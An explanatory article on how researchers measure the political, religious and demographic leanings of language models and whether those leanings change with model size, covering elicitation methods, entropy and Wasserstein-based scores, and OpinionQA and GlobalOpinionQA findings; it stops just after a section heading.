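# Political and Ideological Opinions Expressed by Language Models as They Grow in Size

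## How a language model's opinions are drawn out and measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. People use these models to summarise the news, check arguments and draft speeches, and the models often answer political or religious questions. Researchers have therefore begun to give them the questionnaires that pollsters give to people and compare the models' answers with people's.

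Some of this research examines whether models' political answers change as the models grow. Larger models generally do better on tests of knowledge and skill. They might also state firmer views, lean further to one side, contradict themselves less, or come to resemble a different part of the public. Any of these changes would bear on the hope that growth alone will make models neutral or wise. Published findings conflict, partly because of how researchers elicit opinions from models.

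### Pretrained models, tuned models and size

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "preposterous", which a model might split into three tokens. A model's vocabulary usually contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

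In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of tokens of existing text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. A model trained in no other way is called a pretrained model, or base model. Such a model only continues text, so given a question, it may write an answer, or more questions if the passage looks like the start of an exam paper.

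Most people have only used instruction-tuned models ("tuned models" for short), which developers make by training a pretrained model further with instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or both. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on examples that people have picked or written to show good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a predictor of which responses people prefer and use its output as a reward. Because particular people choose or write the examples and rate the responses, tuning is a second point at which their views can enter the model.

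If a small pretrained model gives bland answers and a large tuned model gives pointed ones, the difference can't be attributed to size alone, because the models also differ in tuning. It can also be unclear which models have been tuned. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used vendors' public information to sort nine commercial models into pretrained and tuned, and they warn that some of the models they classed as pretrained may also have had instruction tuning.

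A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Chang and Bergen put the usual range in 2023 at 100 million to 500 billion. Larger models have usually also learned from more text, because developers who want the most from their computing budget increase the training text roughly in proportion to the parameters. Vendors often don't disclose parameter counts, so some studies rank models by a benchmark score instead. This is a workable substitute, but better data and tuning also raise benchmark scores.

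### Why a text predictor answers at all

Pretraining does not require a language model to give opinions, but the training text is full of them, in editorials, forum arguments, sermons and published poll results. When a prompt looks like a survey question with lettered options and ends in "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the likely ones are what people write after survey questions.

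Santurkar and colleagues use the word "opinion" for brevity. They say they do not regard the models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people who helped make them. They suggest that the pretrained models in their study resembled one another because all had learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers. On that view, a pretrained model's 60/40 split between "agree" and "disagree" is close to an estimate that 60 per cent of the people who might plausibly have written the text would agree. A tuned model's split is harder to read this way, because training has pushed the model towards the single voice of an assistant. The same 60/40 split may then be just a lukewarm answer.

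### Direction, strength and consistency

Claims that larger models are "more opinionated" can refer to at least three properties of their answers. Opinion direction is the side the answers favour. Opinion strength is how far the answers are from indifference, or from the neutral point of a scale. Opinion consistency is how compatible the answers are across wordings, topics, languages or repeated trials.

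For example, a researcher might write ten versions of a statement in favour of higher taxes on large incomes and record the probability that a model gives to "agree" for each one.

| Case | Probability of "agree" over the ten wordings | What differs from the starting case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% on all ten | |
| Second model | 40% on all ten | direction only |
| Third model | 95% on all ten | strength only |
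| Fourth model | 60% on eight, 40% on two | consistency only |

The fourth model's answers still lean towards "agree" overall, and each is as far from an even split as before, but two now fall on the opposite side.

In practice, people conflate how much a model's answer changes across paraphrases with how much probability it puts on its answer to a single wording. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stances that shift across paraphrases as "weakly held positions". That is often a fair guess, because a small change in wording can flip a model that is split 52/48 between "agree" and "disagree". But a model can also put 99% on "agree" for one wording and 99% on "disagree" for another, so a shift doesn't always mean the model was close to evenly split.

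Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, separate the two with a standard identity from probability theory. They put a political questionnaire to eight tuned models, each under 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, option order and similar choices. If C is the score that comes out and s is the particular version of the prompt, then

Var(C) = E_s( Var(C | s) ) + Var_s( E(C | s) )

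The first term is the variation that remains when the prompt stays fixed. It is large when the model spreads its probability over several answers, meaning its opinion is weak. The second term is the variation that comes from changing the prompt, and it is large when the model is inconsistent. Suppose a statement is worded two ways, and "agree" counts as +1 and "disagree" as −1. A model that splits 50/50 on both wordings has an average score of 0 and a variance of 1, all of it in the first term. A model that always agrees with one wording and always disagrees with the other has the same average and variance, but all of the variance is in the second term. The average score alone would place both models in the political centre. Debevc and colleagues likewise note that a small model that scores near the middle of a political map may be moderate, or may have barely responded to the content of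 the statements.

The consistency a study finds also depends on what it compares. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a 62-statement questionnaire could change a model's overall scores substantially, although its answers to individual statements correlated at 0.79 to 0.97 between the two versions. Santurkar and colleagues measure consistency more coarsely, as the share of topics on which a model is closest to the same human group it resembles most overall. A model could score well on this measure even if it reversed its answers to half of the paraphrased questions.

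### From a question to an opinion distribution

In the standard procedure, researchers read the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers instead of having it write a sentence. One of the questions that Santurkar and colleagues took from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, is about confidence in the military. It has four ordered answers, from a great deal of confidence to none at all, plus an option to refuse. The steps below show how a researcher uses such a question, with invented numbers.

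1. The researcher types out the question, lists the options as A to E, and ends the prompt with "Answer:".
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher looks only at the letters. Say A has 0.18, B 0.12, C 0.06 and D 0.04.
3. These add up to 0.40. The rest lies on other tokens, such as "The" or a line break, or on the refusal. The researcher divides each number by 0.40 and gets 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%.
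4. The refusal option, E, stays out of this calculation, because it has no place on the scale from most to least confidence. The researcher reports its share separately.

The four rescaled percentages are the model's opinion distribution for that question. If the software returns logarithms of probabilities, as it often does, step 3 begins by exponentiating them.

Step 3 discards the total probability that the model gave to the four letters. A model with 0.0018, 0.0012, 0.0006 and 0.0004 on the letters ends up with the same 45/30/15/10, although it put almost all of its probability on something other than an answer. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this and found that the letters together held at least 30% on average in every model. Some vendors disclose only the top few probabilities, so where a letter was missing from the returned list, they filled in the highest value it could have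 had. The letters themselves can also affect the result, since many models favour whichever option is labelled "A", a tendency known as A-bias.

Researchers can also ask a tuned model to state a distribution as percentages. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this method with reading next-token probabilities. They told each model the probability that a coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The next-token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the given odds. When the model wrote out thirty flips in a row or stated the odds, the results were much closer. Stated percentages are therefore useful for forecasting how a group of people will answer. They are less useful for finding out which way the model itself leans, because a model can describe a divided public accurately and still give the same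 reply every time it is asked.

### Reading what the model writes

Chatbot users don't see next-token probabilities, so another way to measure a model's opinions is to let it write a response and then sort that response into the answer options. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that the field began with probabilities because early pretrained models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was often uninterpretable, and ranking the options by probability was the only way to get an answer. This reason largely no longer applies to tuned models, and the first token has become a worse guide to their answers because they may open with "Sure" or a polite refusal.

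*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used 414 opinion questions to measure how often the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the model's written reply. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7 billion parameters, and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model. Refusals account for a good part of these mismatches, as the small model declined to answer about half the questions and the large one fewer than a tenth. In the remaining mismatches, the written reply chose a different option from the one with the highest first-token probability.

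The same study asked each question ten times with the options shuffled and computed the entropy of the ten answers, where lower entropy means a more consistent model. Under the loosest instruction, entropy based on first-token probabilities fell from 1.19 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter one, while entropy based on written replies barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.43. Consistency therefore improves greatly with size by the first measure but not by the second. The second measure isn't necessarily the right one, because some of the small model's consistency in writing may come from repeatedly refusing to answer.

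In a much larger comparison, the discrepancy runs the same way round in one respect and the opposite way in another. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, ran eight ways of getting a fixed-choice answer through ten tuned models, 32 million simulated responses in all. Their models were playing described American and German survey respondents, so this is not a measurement of the models' own leanings. It does show how steady each method is when the answer list changes its labels or its order. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, went like this:

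| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Forced choice of one valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, sorted into options afterwards | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

In this study, consistency rises with model size under the written methods but not under first-token probabilities. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither result refutes the other. Still, it is unwise to accept any trend in consistency without checking how the researchers measured it.

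Written answers can hide how strongly a model leans towards an opinion. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), a model that gives "agree" a 55% probability and one that gives it 99% will both write "agree" every time. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) use a similar setup. They show models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and ask for a stance in five fixed-choice formats, with randomness turned off, and then in two open-ended ones. This design is good at detecting the direction and consistency of a model's stance, but reveals little about its strength. They also keep only the posts on which the formats broadly agree, so their totals for support and opposition describe the more stable part of a model's behaviour.

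To measure how strongly a model favors an answer from its text alone, a researcher has to draw many answers with the randomness left on. Researchers usually draw only a few. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses five per question in one of its methods. Five draws from a model that splits 99/1 between two answers are identical about 95% of the time, but so are five draws from a 90/10 model about 59% of the time, and the two models are then indistinguishable. Meister and colleagues report that even when the true distribution is known perfectly, thirty draws from it miss it by 0.115 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The randomness setting, called temperature, also affects the results. At 0.7, the value used in the five-draw method, a 90/10 split comes out at about 96/4, so the answers look firmer than the underlying probabilities.

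A person or a program must then classify the text. Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option only 55% of the time, whereas a small model they trained on a thousand hand-labelled replies reached 99%. Osman and colleagues used another language model as judge, and human checkers agreed with it on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments. Their sample was small, but an error rate of 10 to 20% would obscure many of the differences between models that such studies discuss.

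Results also depend on how strongly the prompt pushes the model to answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that models give substantively different answers when they aren't forced to pick an option, and different answers again in open-ended writing. Debevc and colleagues saw scores shift when a model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Probably none of these methods is the single correct one. Probabilities are the natural measure for pretrained models and written text for tuned ones, which makes the two kinds hard to compare on equal terms.

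### Strength as a number: normalised entropy

Given an opinion distribution, researchers need a figure for how spread out it is. The usual one is entropy. For k options with probabilities p₁ to p_k, normalised entropy is

H = − ( p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_k log p_k ) / log k

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides the entropy of a model's answer distribution by log k, where k is the number of options, so that questions with different numbers of options are on one scale. The result is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability.

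Suppose a smaller model gives "yes" a 55% probability on a yes/no question and a larger model gives it 99%. Both favour "yes", but the larger model does so much more strongly, and the normalised entropy of its answer is about 0.08, compared with 0.99 for the smaller model. A study of "growing bias" that records only the most probable answer would enter "yes" for both models and miss this change.

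Some language models put nearly all their probability on one answer. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares the probabilities models give to "for" and "against" on material from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It reports that the GPT models' distributions peak close to 1.0, higher than those of the other models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes, from earlier work, that next-token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than opinion among people.

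Entropy does not depend on the order of the options, so a model split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" gets the same value as one split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree". It also does not distinguish a strong view from a firm refusal to take sides. A model that answers "neither good nor bad" with 99% probability has an entropy near 0, even though that answer is neutral. When a question offers a middle option, lower entropy in larger models may mean that they are more opinionated or more reliably non-committal, so one has to check which options gained probability.

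### Closeness to people: the representativeness score

The other common number compares a model's distribution with that of a human group. Santurkar and colleagues define, for a question with N ordered options,

score = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

and average it over all questions. WD is the Wasserstein distance: the least amount of "moving" that turns one distribution into the other, where shifting all the probability by one step along the scale costs 1. The largest possible distance is N − 1, from one end to the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

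Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it respects the order of the options. Suppose every person in a group answers "a great deal". One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", and another puts all of it on "not at all". Measures that ignore order, such as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences), give both models the worst possible result. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, which gives scores of 0.667 and 0. This advantage disappears when the options have no order, as in a question about which party someone voted for, so Ahnert and colleagues use total variation for vote choice and the Wasserstein distance for agreement scales. Surveys often list options such as "neither" last, and Santurkar and colleagues place these at the average position of the others.

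For ordered options, the distance between two distributions is easy to compute. Each distribution's probabilities are added up from the first option onwards, and the distance is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals. For example, a human group might answer 30/30/20/20 over four options, while model X puts 25% on each option and model Y puts 100% on the first.

| Running total up to | Humans | Model X | Gap | Model Y | Gap |
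|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Option 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Option 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Distance | | | 0.20 | | 1.30 |

Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives Model X a score of 0.933 and Model Y a score of 0.567.

Model X looks highly representative even though it expresses no opinion and would give the same four probabilities for any question. Model Y scores badly partly because it picked an extreme option, but if it were certain of the second option, its best possible choice, it would still score only 0.70. Even a model that leans the same way as the public but more firmly, at 45/35/12/8, scores 0.843, which is lower than Model X. With four options, a model that gives every option equal probability always scores at least 0.5, whatever people answer, while a model that is certain of one option can score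 0.

Suppose a second human group answers 70/20/5/5. Model X scores 0.65 against this group and 0.933 against the first. The scores differ only because the first group is more evenly divided, so the higher score does not show that Model X "represents" that group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that much of the apparent likeness between models and particular populations arises this way.

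The effect also appears in real measurements. Meister and colleagues asked models to imitate the answers of demographic groups and measured the error as total variation distance. A baseline that gave every option the same probability had an error of 0.363. The next-token probabilities of GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 did worse, with errors of 0.455, 0.495 and 0.550. A second baseline, which put all the probability on the human group's most common answer, did worst, at about 0.71.

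Temperature scaling, which flattens a distribution without changing the order in which it ranks the options, reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273 and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296, but barely changed Llama 3's. A good part of the two OpenAI models' apparent mismatch with human opinion therefore came from putting too much probability on the options they favoured.

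## Which groups' survey answers pretrained models resemble as they grow

Santurkar and colleagues devised the representativeness score to compare language models' opinions with those of the American public. Their study is still one of the few to include pretrained models of different sizes. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice Pew poll questions and used it to compare nine commercial models with 60 groups of Americans. The models date from the early 2020s, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers have since mostly studied other questions about pretrained models.

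### The polls and the models

Pew ran the 15 polls between April 2017 and July 2021, on subjects including guns, driverless vehicles, gender, privacy, trust in science and economic inequality. Between about 2,500 and 10,000 people answered each poll. Pew also records each respondent's age, income, party, religion and other traits, so the researchers could work out how groups such as Catholics or widowed people answered each question. They then gave each model the bare question, without describing an imaginary respondent, and compared its opinion distribution with each group's.

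Judging by the vendors' descriptions, four of the nine models are pretrained, and they form two pairs. OpenAI's ada has 350 million parameters and its davinci has 175 billion, 500 times as many. AI21 Labs' j1-grande has 17 billion parameters and its j1-jumbo has 178 billion.

The AI21 pair is weaker evidence about the effect of size, partly because Santurkar and colleagues say that j1-grande may have been instruction-tuned. AI21 also disclosed only the ten most probable next tokens, while OpenAI disclosed a hundred. The AI21 scores may therefore depend more on probabilities filled in for missing answer choices, which can make a model's answers look more evenly spread than they are.

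Each of the 60 groups gave answers closer to those of Americans as a whole than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

### Political ideology and party

The table shows the pretrained models' scores against five groups of people, sorted by how they describe their own politics. The last row is the "very conservative" score minus the "very liberal" score.

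| Group | ada (350M) | davinci (175B) | j1-grande (17B) | j1-jumbo (178B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.797 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.814 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| Gap | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

All four models are closest to moderates and slightly closer to very conservative people than to very liberal ones. The gap between those last two groups is smaller in the larger model of each pair, but two pairs are far too few to establish a trend, and the gaps are small. On a four-option question, moving 6% of the probability to the next option changes the score by 0.020.

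The gap also shrank for different reasons in the two pairs. The larger OpenAI model resembles every ideological group less than the smaller one does, but its score is 0.039 lower for very conservative people and only 0.023 lower for very liberal people. In the AI21 pair, the larger model scores 0.008 lower for very conservative people and about 0.005 higher for the two liberal groups.

Each smaller model is marginally closer to Republicans than to Democrats, while each larger model is closer to Democrats. This could suggest a shift to the left with size. Santurkar and colleagues also repeated the test with each question's options in random order, which helps show how much these small differences depend on option order.

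| Difference in scores | Option order | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative minus very liberal | Pew's order | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Very conservative minus very liberal | Shuffled | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Republican minus Democrat | Pew's order | 0.001 | −0.012 | 0.005 | −0.009 |
| Republican minus Democrat | Shuffled | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

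With shuffled options, all four models are slightly closer to Republicans, so the apparent switch between parties disappears. The ideological gap still halves from the smaller OpenAI model to the larger, but in the AI21 pair it now grows with size. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that shuffling leaves the overall trends unchanged. That seems right for the broad ranking of groups, since moderates still come first for every pretrained model, but the effect of size is smaller and does depend on the order of the options.

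Whether the larger model looks more or less like the public can depend on the prompt. On 500 questions where groups often disagree, the smaller model ada scored 0.826 for similarity to the whole public and the larger davinci scored 0.793. When the researchers put an instruction and a sample question first, ada scored 0.832 and davinci 0.852. The AI21 models also swapped places, with the smaller rising from 0.815 to 0.849 and the larger from 0.819 to 0.843.

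Results were also mixed when the models were told which group to imitate. For 22 of the groups, Santurkar and colleagues described the group in the prompt in three different ways and kept whichever description worked best on each question. The larger OpenAI model matched all 22 groups better than the smaller one, but the larger AI21 model matched nearly all of them slightly worse than the smaller one.

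### Income, education and age

| Family income | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| $30,000–$50,000 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.807 |
| $75,000–$100,000 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| Gap, lowest to highest | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

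All four pretrained models give survey answers closest to those of the poorest respondents, and the match gets worse with each step up in income. This pattern barely changes with model size. Similarly, all four models are closest to people under 30 and furthest from people over 65, with a gap in similarity of 0.024 to 0.028.

Pretrained models most resemble people who didn't finish high school and least resemble people with postgraduate degrees, but this gap narrows a little with size. It falls from 0.035 to 0.026 in the OpenAI pair and from 0.039 to 0.034 in the AI21 pair. When the answer options are shuffled, the gap still falls in both pairs, though by only 0.001 in the AI21 pair.

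Santurkar and colleagues attribute the similarity among pretrained models to the internet text they share, but it would be a little odd if the internet's writers were mostly poor and without a high-school diploma. The models' resemblance to these groups could also come from how evenly each group's answers are split, which the next section examines.

### Religion

The religious categories are the respondents' own descriptions of their present religion.

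| Religion | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.824 | 0.789 | 0.813 | 0.815 |
| Jewish | 0.800 | 0.772 | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Other | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.791 | 0.794 |
| Agnostic | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| Muslim | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
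| Hindu | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| Atheist | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| Buddhist | 0.783 | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.782 |
| Orthodox | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.773 |

The pretrained models are closest to Protestants, Catholics and people who answer "nothing in particular", the three largest religious categories in the United States. Santurkar and colleagues mention only Protestants and Catholics in their summary, but the "nothing in particular" group is just as close and comes first for two of the four models. The groups at the bottom of the table are mostly small, and a poll of a few thousand people may include only a few dozen members of each. Their answer distributions are therefore noisy, which by itself tends to lower any model's score against them.

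Only 12 of the 1,498 questions are about religion, so a high score for Protestants mostly reflects similar answers on guns, privacy, family life and the economy, not religious belief. The pretrained models also show no obvious religious leaning when respondents are grouped by how often they attend services. Their scores for people who attend more than once a week differ by at most 0.003 from their scores for people who never attend, and all four models are closest to people who attend once or twice a month.

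The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched religions stays between 0.040 and 0.044 in all four models, so the larger models do not match different religious groups more evenly than the smaller ones. Size probably does not explain the differences in how each group's match changes. The match falls least for Hindus, Muslims and Buddhists from ada to davinci and rises most for them from j1-grande to j1-jumbo, but when the answer options are shuffled, it falls most for these groups between the same two AI21 models.

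More recent studies of religion use tuned models, and none isolates the effect of model size. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models invented descriptions of people and mostly made those people Christian or unaffiliated. This resembles the top of the table above, but anyone describing typical Americans would do the same. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) put 150 everyday ethical questions to 27 models and found that they mention religion less often than people expect. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), all 20 models encouraged some religious conversions more than others. Different models favoured different religions, which the study interprets as a sign that tuning has an effect beyond that of the training text.

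### Consistency across topics

A model that is closest to moderates overall might still answer like conservatives on crime and like liberals on health care. To measure how consistent a model is across topics, Santurkar and colleagues calculated the share of topics on which it stays closest to the group it resembles most overall. They averaged this consistency score over attributes such as income, ideology and religion.

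Topic consistency does not rise with size in either pair of models. It falls from 0.622 for ada to 0.562 for davinci and is 0.612 for both AI21 models. The fall is small, since 0.06 amounts to between one and two of the 23 topics. The measure can also change easily when a model's closest groups are nearly tied. For ada, the scores for Protestants, Catholics and people with no particular religion lie within 0.004 of each other, so a slight change on one topic could put a different group first.

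OpenAI's tuned models text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 each have 175 billion parameters, but they score 0.405, 0.502 and 0.575. Changes in training at the same size affected this score almost three times as much as the 500-fold increase in size between the two pretrained models.

The probability that pretrained models put on the "Refused" option gives a rough clue to whether the larger ones respond more to what the options mean. People refused about 1.5% of the time. The smaller models put 17.1% (ada) and 21.2% (j1-grande) of their probability on refusing, about what a model would if it ignored the options' meaning and spread its probability evenly over five or six of them. The larger models put 13.7% and 13.2% on refusing, which is closer to the human rate, but a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters still gave it roughly nine times as much weight as people did.

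### The contrast with a tuned model

The tuned text-davinci-003 is as large as davinci, but its opinions are very different. It usually puts more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden. It scores 0.661 against very conservative people, 0.705 against moderates and 0.721 against liberals, all lower than davinci's scores. It scores 0.050 higher against very liberal people than against very conservative people, which is a larger ideological gap than any pretrained model shows.

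Santurkar and colleagues then tested whether this model had picked up the typical view of some group. They sharpened each group's answers until almost everyone in it seemed to choose the group's most common option, then compared the model with these sharpened groups on contentious topics. It matched the sharpened liberals and moderates well, answering as if all liberals agreed with each other. On religion it aligned with conservatives instead, but that finding is weak because there were so few questions on the subject.

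Tuning can produce this kind of exaggeration from a modest imbalance in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of two groups' majority answers. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the more common group by more than its share of the mixture.

### Newer pretrained models

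The works consulted here do not include *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an often-cited 2022 study of model size and stated views. Two more recent studies ask pretrained models of several sizes Pew survey questions, but mostly tell them to answer as members of a particular group. They therefore mainly test how well a model can imitate people, rather than whom it resembles without such instructions.

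Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, asked four openly available models to answer OpinionQA questions as 22 American groups would. According to Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, Suh and colleagues deliberately chose pretrained models. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better. A model that gave every option the same probability would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of real respondents would score 0.031.

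| How the prompt identifies the group | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to an earlier survey question | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| A first-person statement | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| An instruction to answer as a member | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.209 |

The larger Llama models do better with the first two kinds of prompt but worse with the third, perhaps because pretrained models have not learned to follow instructions. The models also differ in more than size. Llama 3 is a newer generation than Llama 2, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beats Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter model in every row. The only two models from the same generation are the Llama 2 models, and the larger one does better by 0.003 and 0.010 with the first two kinds of prompt and worse by 0.012 with the third.

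Suh and colleagues then trained each model on how Americans had answered 3,229 other Pew questions. The errors fell to 0.106, 0.102, 0.096 and 0.094. After this training, models that differed tenfold in size differed in error by about 0.01.

The study by Grief-Albert and colleagues is more useful for the question of size because two of its three pretrained models, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, belong to the same family. The third is Qwen3 14B. The researchers used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew poll that is also part of OpinionQA. They compared the models with the whole public and with six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with high incomes, and Protestants.

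They used two methods, emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model writes an interviewee's reply without seeing the answer options, and a second model matches the reply to one of them. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of answers. In estimation, the model sees the options and writes what percentage of the group would choose each. The errors below are Wasserstein distances on a scale from 0 to 3, averaged over the public and the six groups.

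| Pretrained model | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.582 | 0.582 |

The larger Olmo model is much better than the smaller one at estimating what people think, but its written answers are no closer to people's answers and may be slightly further away. So a pretrained model can get better at estimating public opinion as it grows without its own answers becoming more like the public's. The small difference in the emulation column is weak evidence, because it comes from one pair of models on one subject and the sorting model agreed only moderately with a human expert (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement).

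The same study checked whether the models reproduce the distances between groups, for example whether Democrats and Republicans are further apart than Protestants and rich people. The correlation with the real distances was 0.68 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and 0.61 for the larger one. Both made the groups too similar, with differences 66% and 70% as large as the real ones, so size again made little difference. The tuned versions of these models made the differences about twice as large as the real ones.

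Results from tuned models fit the idea that larger models are better at estimation. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* compares the percentages that five tuned models wrote down with the answers of OpinionQA groups, where a score of 100 is a perfect match. The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 68.9 for people under 30 and 62.1 for those over 65. The other four models, including Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, scored between 84 and 93 for both groups, and each model's two scores differed by at most 3 points. The models come from different developers, so their training could explain much of the difference in scores between them.

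It is unknown how far these findings extend to today's largest systems. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that developers do not release the pretrained versions of their frontier models, so outside researchers can't test them.

### Surveys across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Its best-known international counterpart is GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset and measured the similarity between a model's answers and each country's as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance reflects how far two distributions lie from their average and, unlike the Wasserstein distance, ignores the order of the options.

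"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" tested a single tuned model from Anthropic, so its results can't show an effect of size. The model's default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most like those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a given country would respond moved the answers towards that country's, but sometimes by way of a stereotype. For example, about 31% of Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian.

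Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, come closer to testing the effect of size, again with tuned models only. They used three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and three generations of OpenAI's commercial models. They told each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, instead of asking for its own view. They then checked whether the topics with the most support in these imaginary surveys also had the most support in real surveys of the countries concerned.

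The study measures progress by a model's score on language benchmarks, which stands in for size. Gemma models with higher scores matched real opinion more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched significantly worse. The best match was a correlation of only about 0.4. The Gemma result also can't be attributed to size alone, because Google trained the two smaller models partly to copy a more capable model and trained the largest in the ordinary way.

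Rystrøm and colleagues also tested whether models matched American values more closely than the values of countries where people speak the language being tested. All six models did so in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. This tendency weakened in Dutch as the Gemma models grew, but it did not change significantly in English or Portuguese in either model family. The best predictor of a good match was how consistently a model answered repeated questions, and the models were much less consistent than human survey samples.

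## Answer labels, option order and question wording as rival explanations

Pretrained models of every size gave survey answers closest to those of poorer people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The cause may be the training text or the letters that label the answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue in detail that it is the letters, and their argument affects most claims that a model's opinions change with size.

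### A census questionnaire for 43 models

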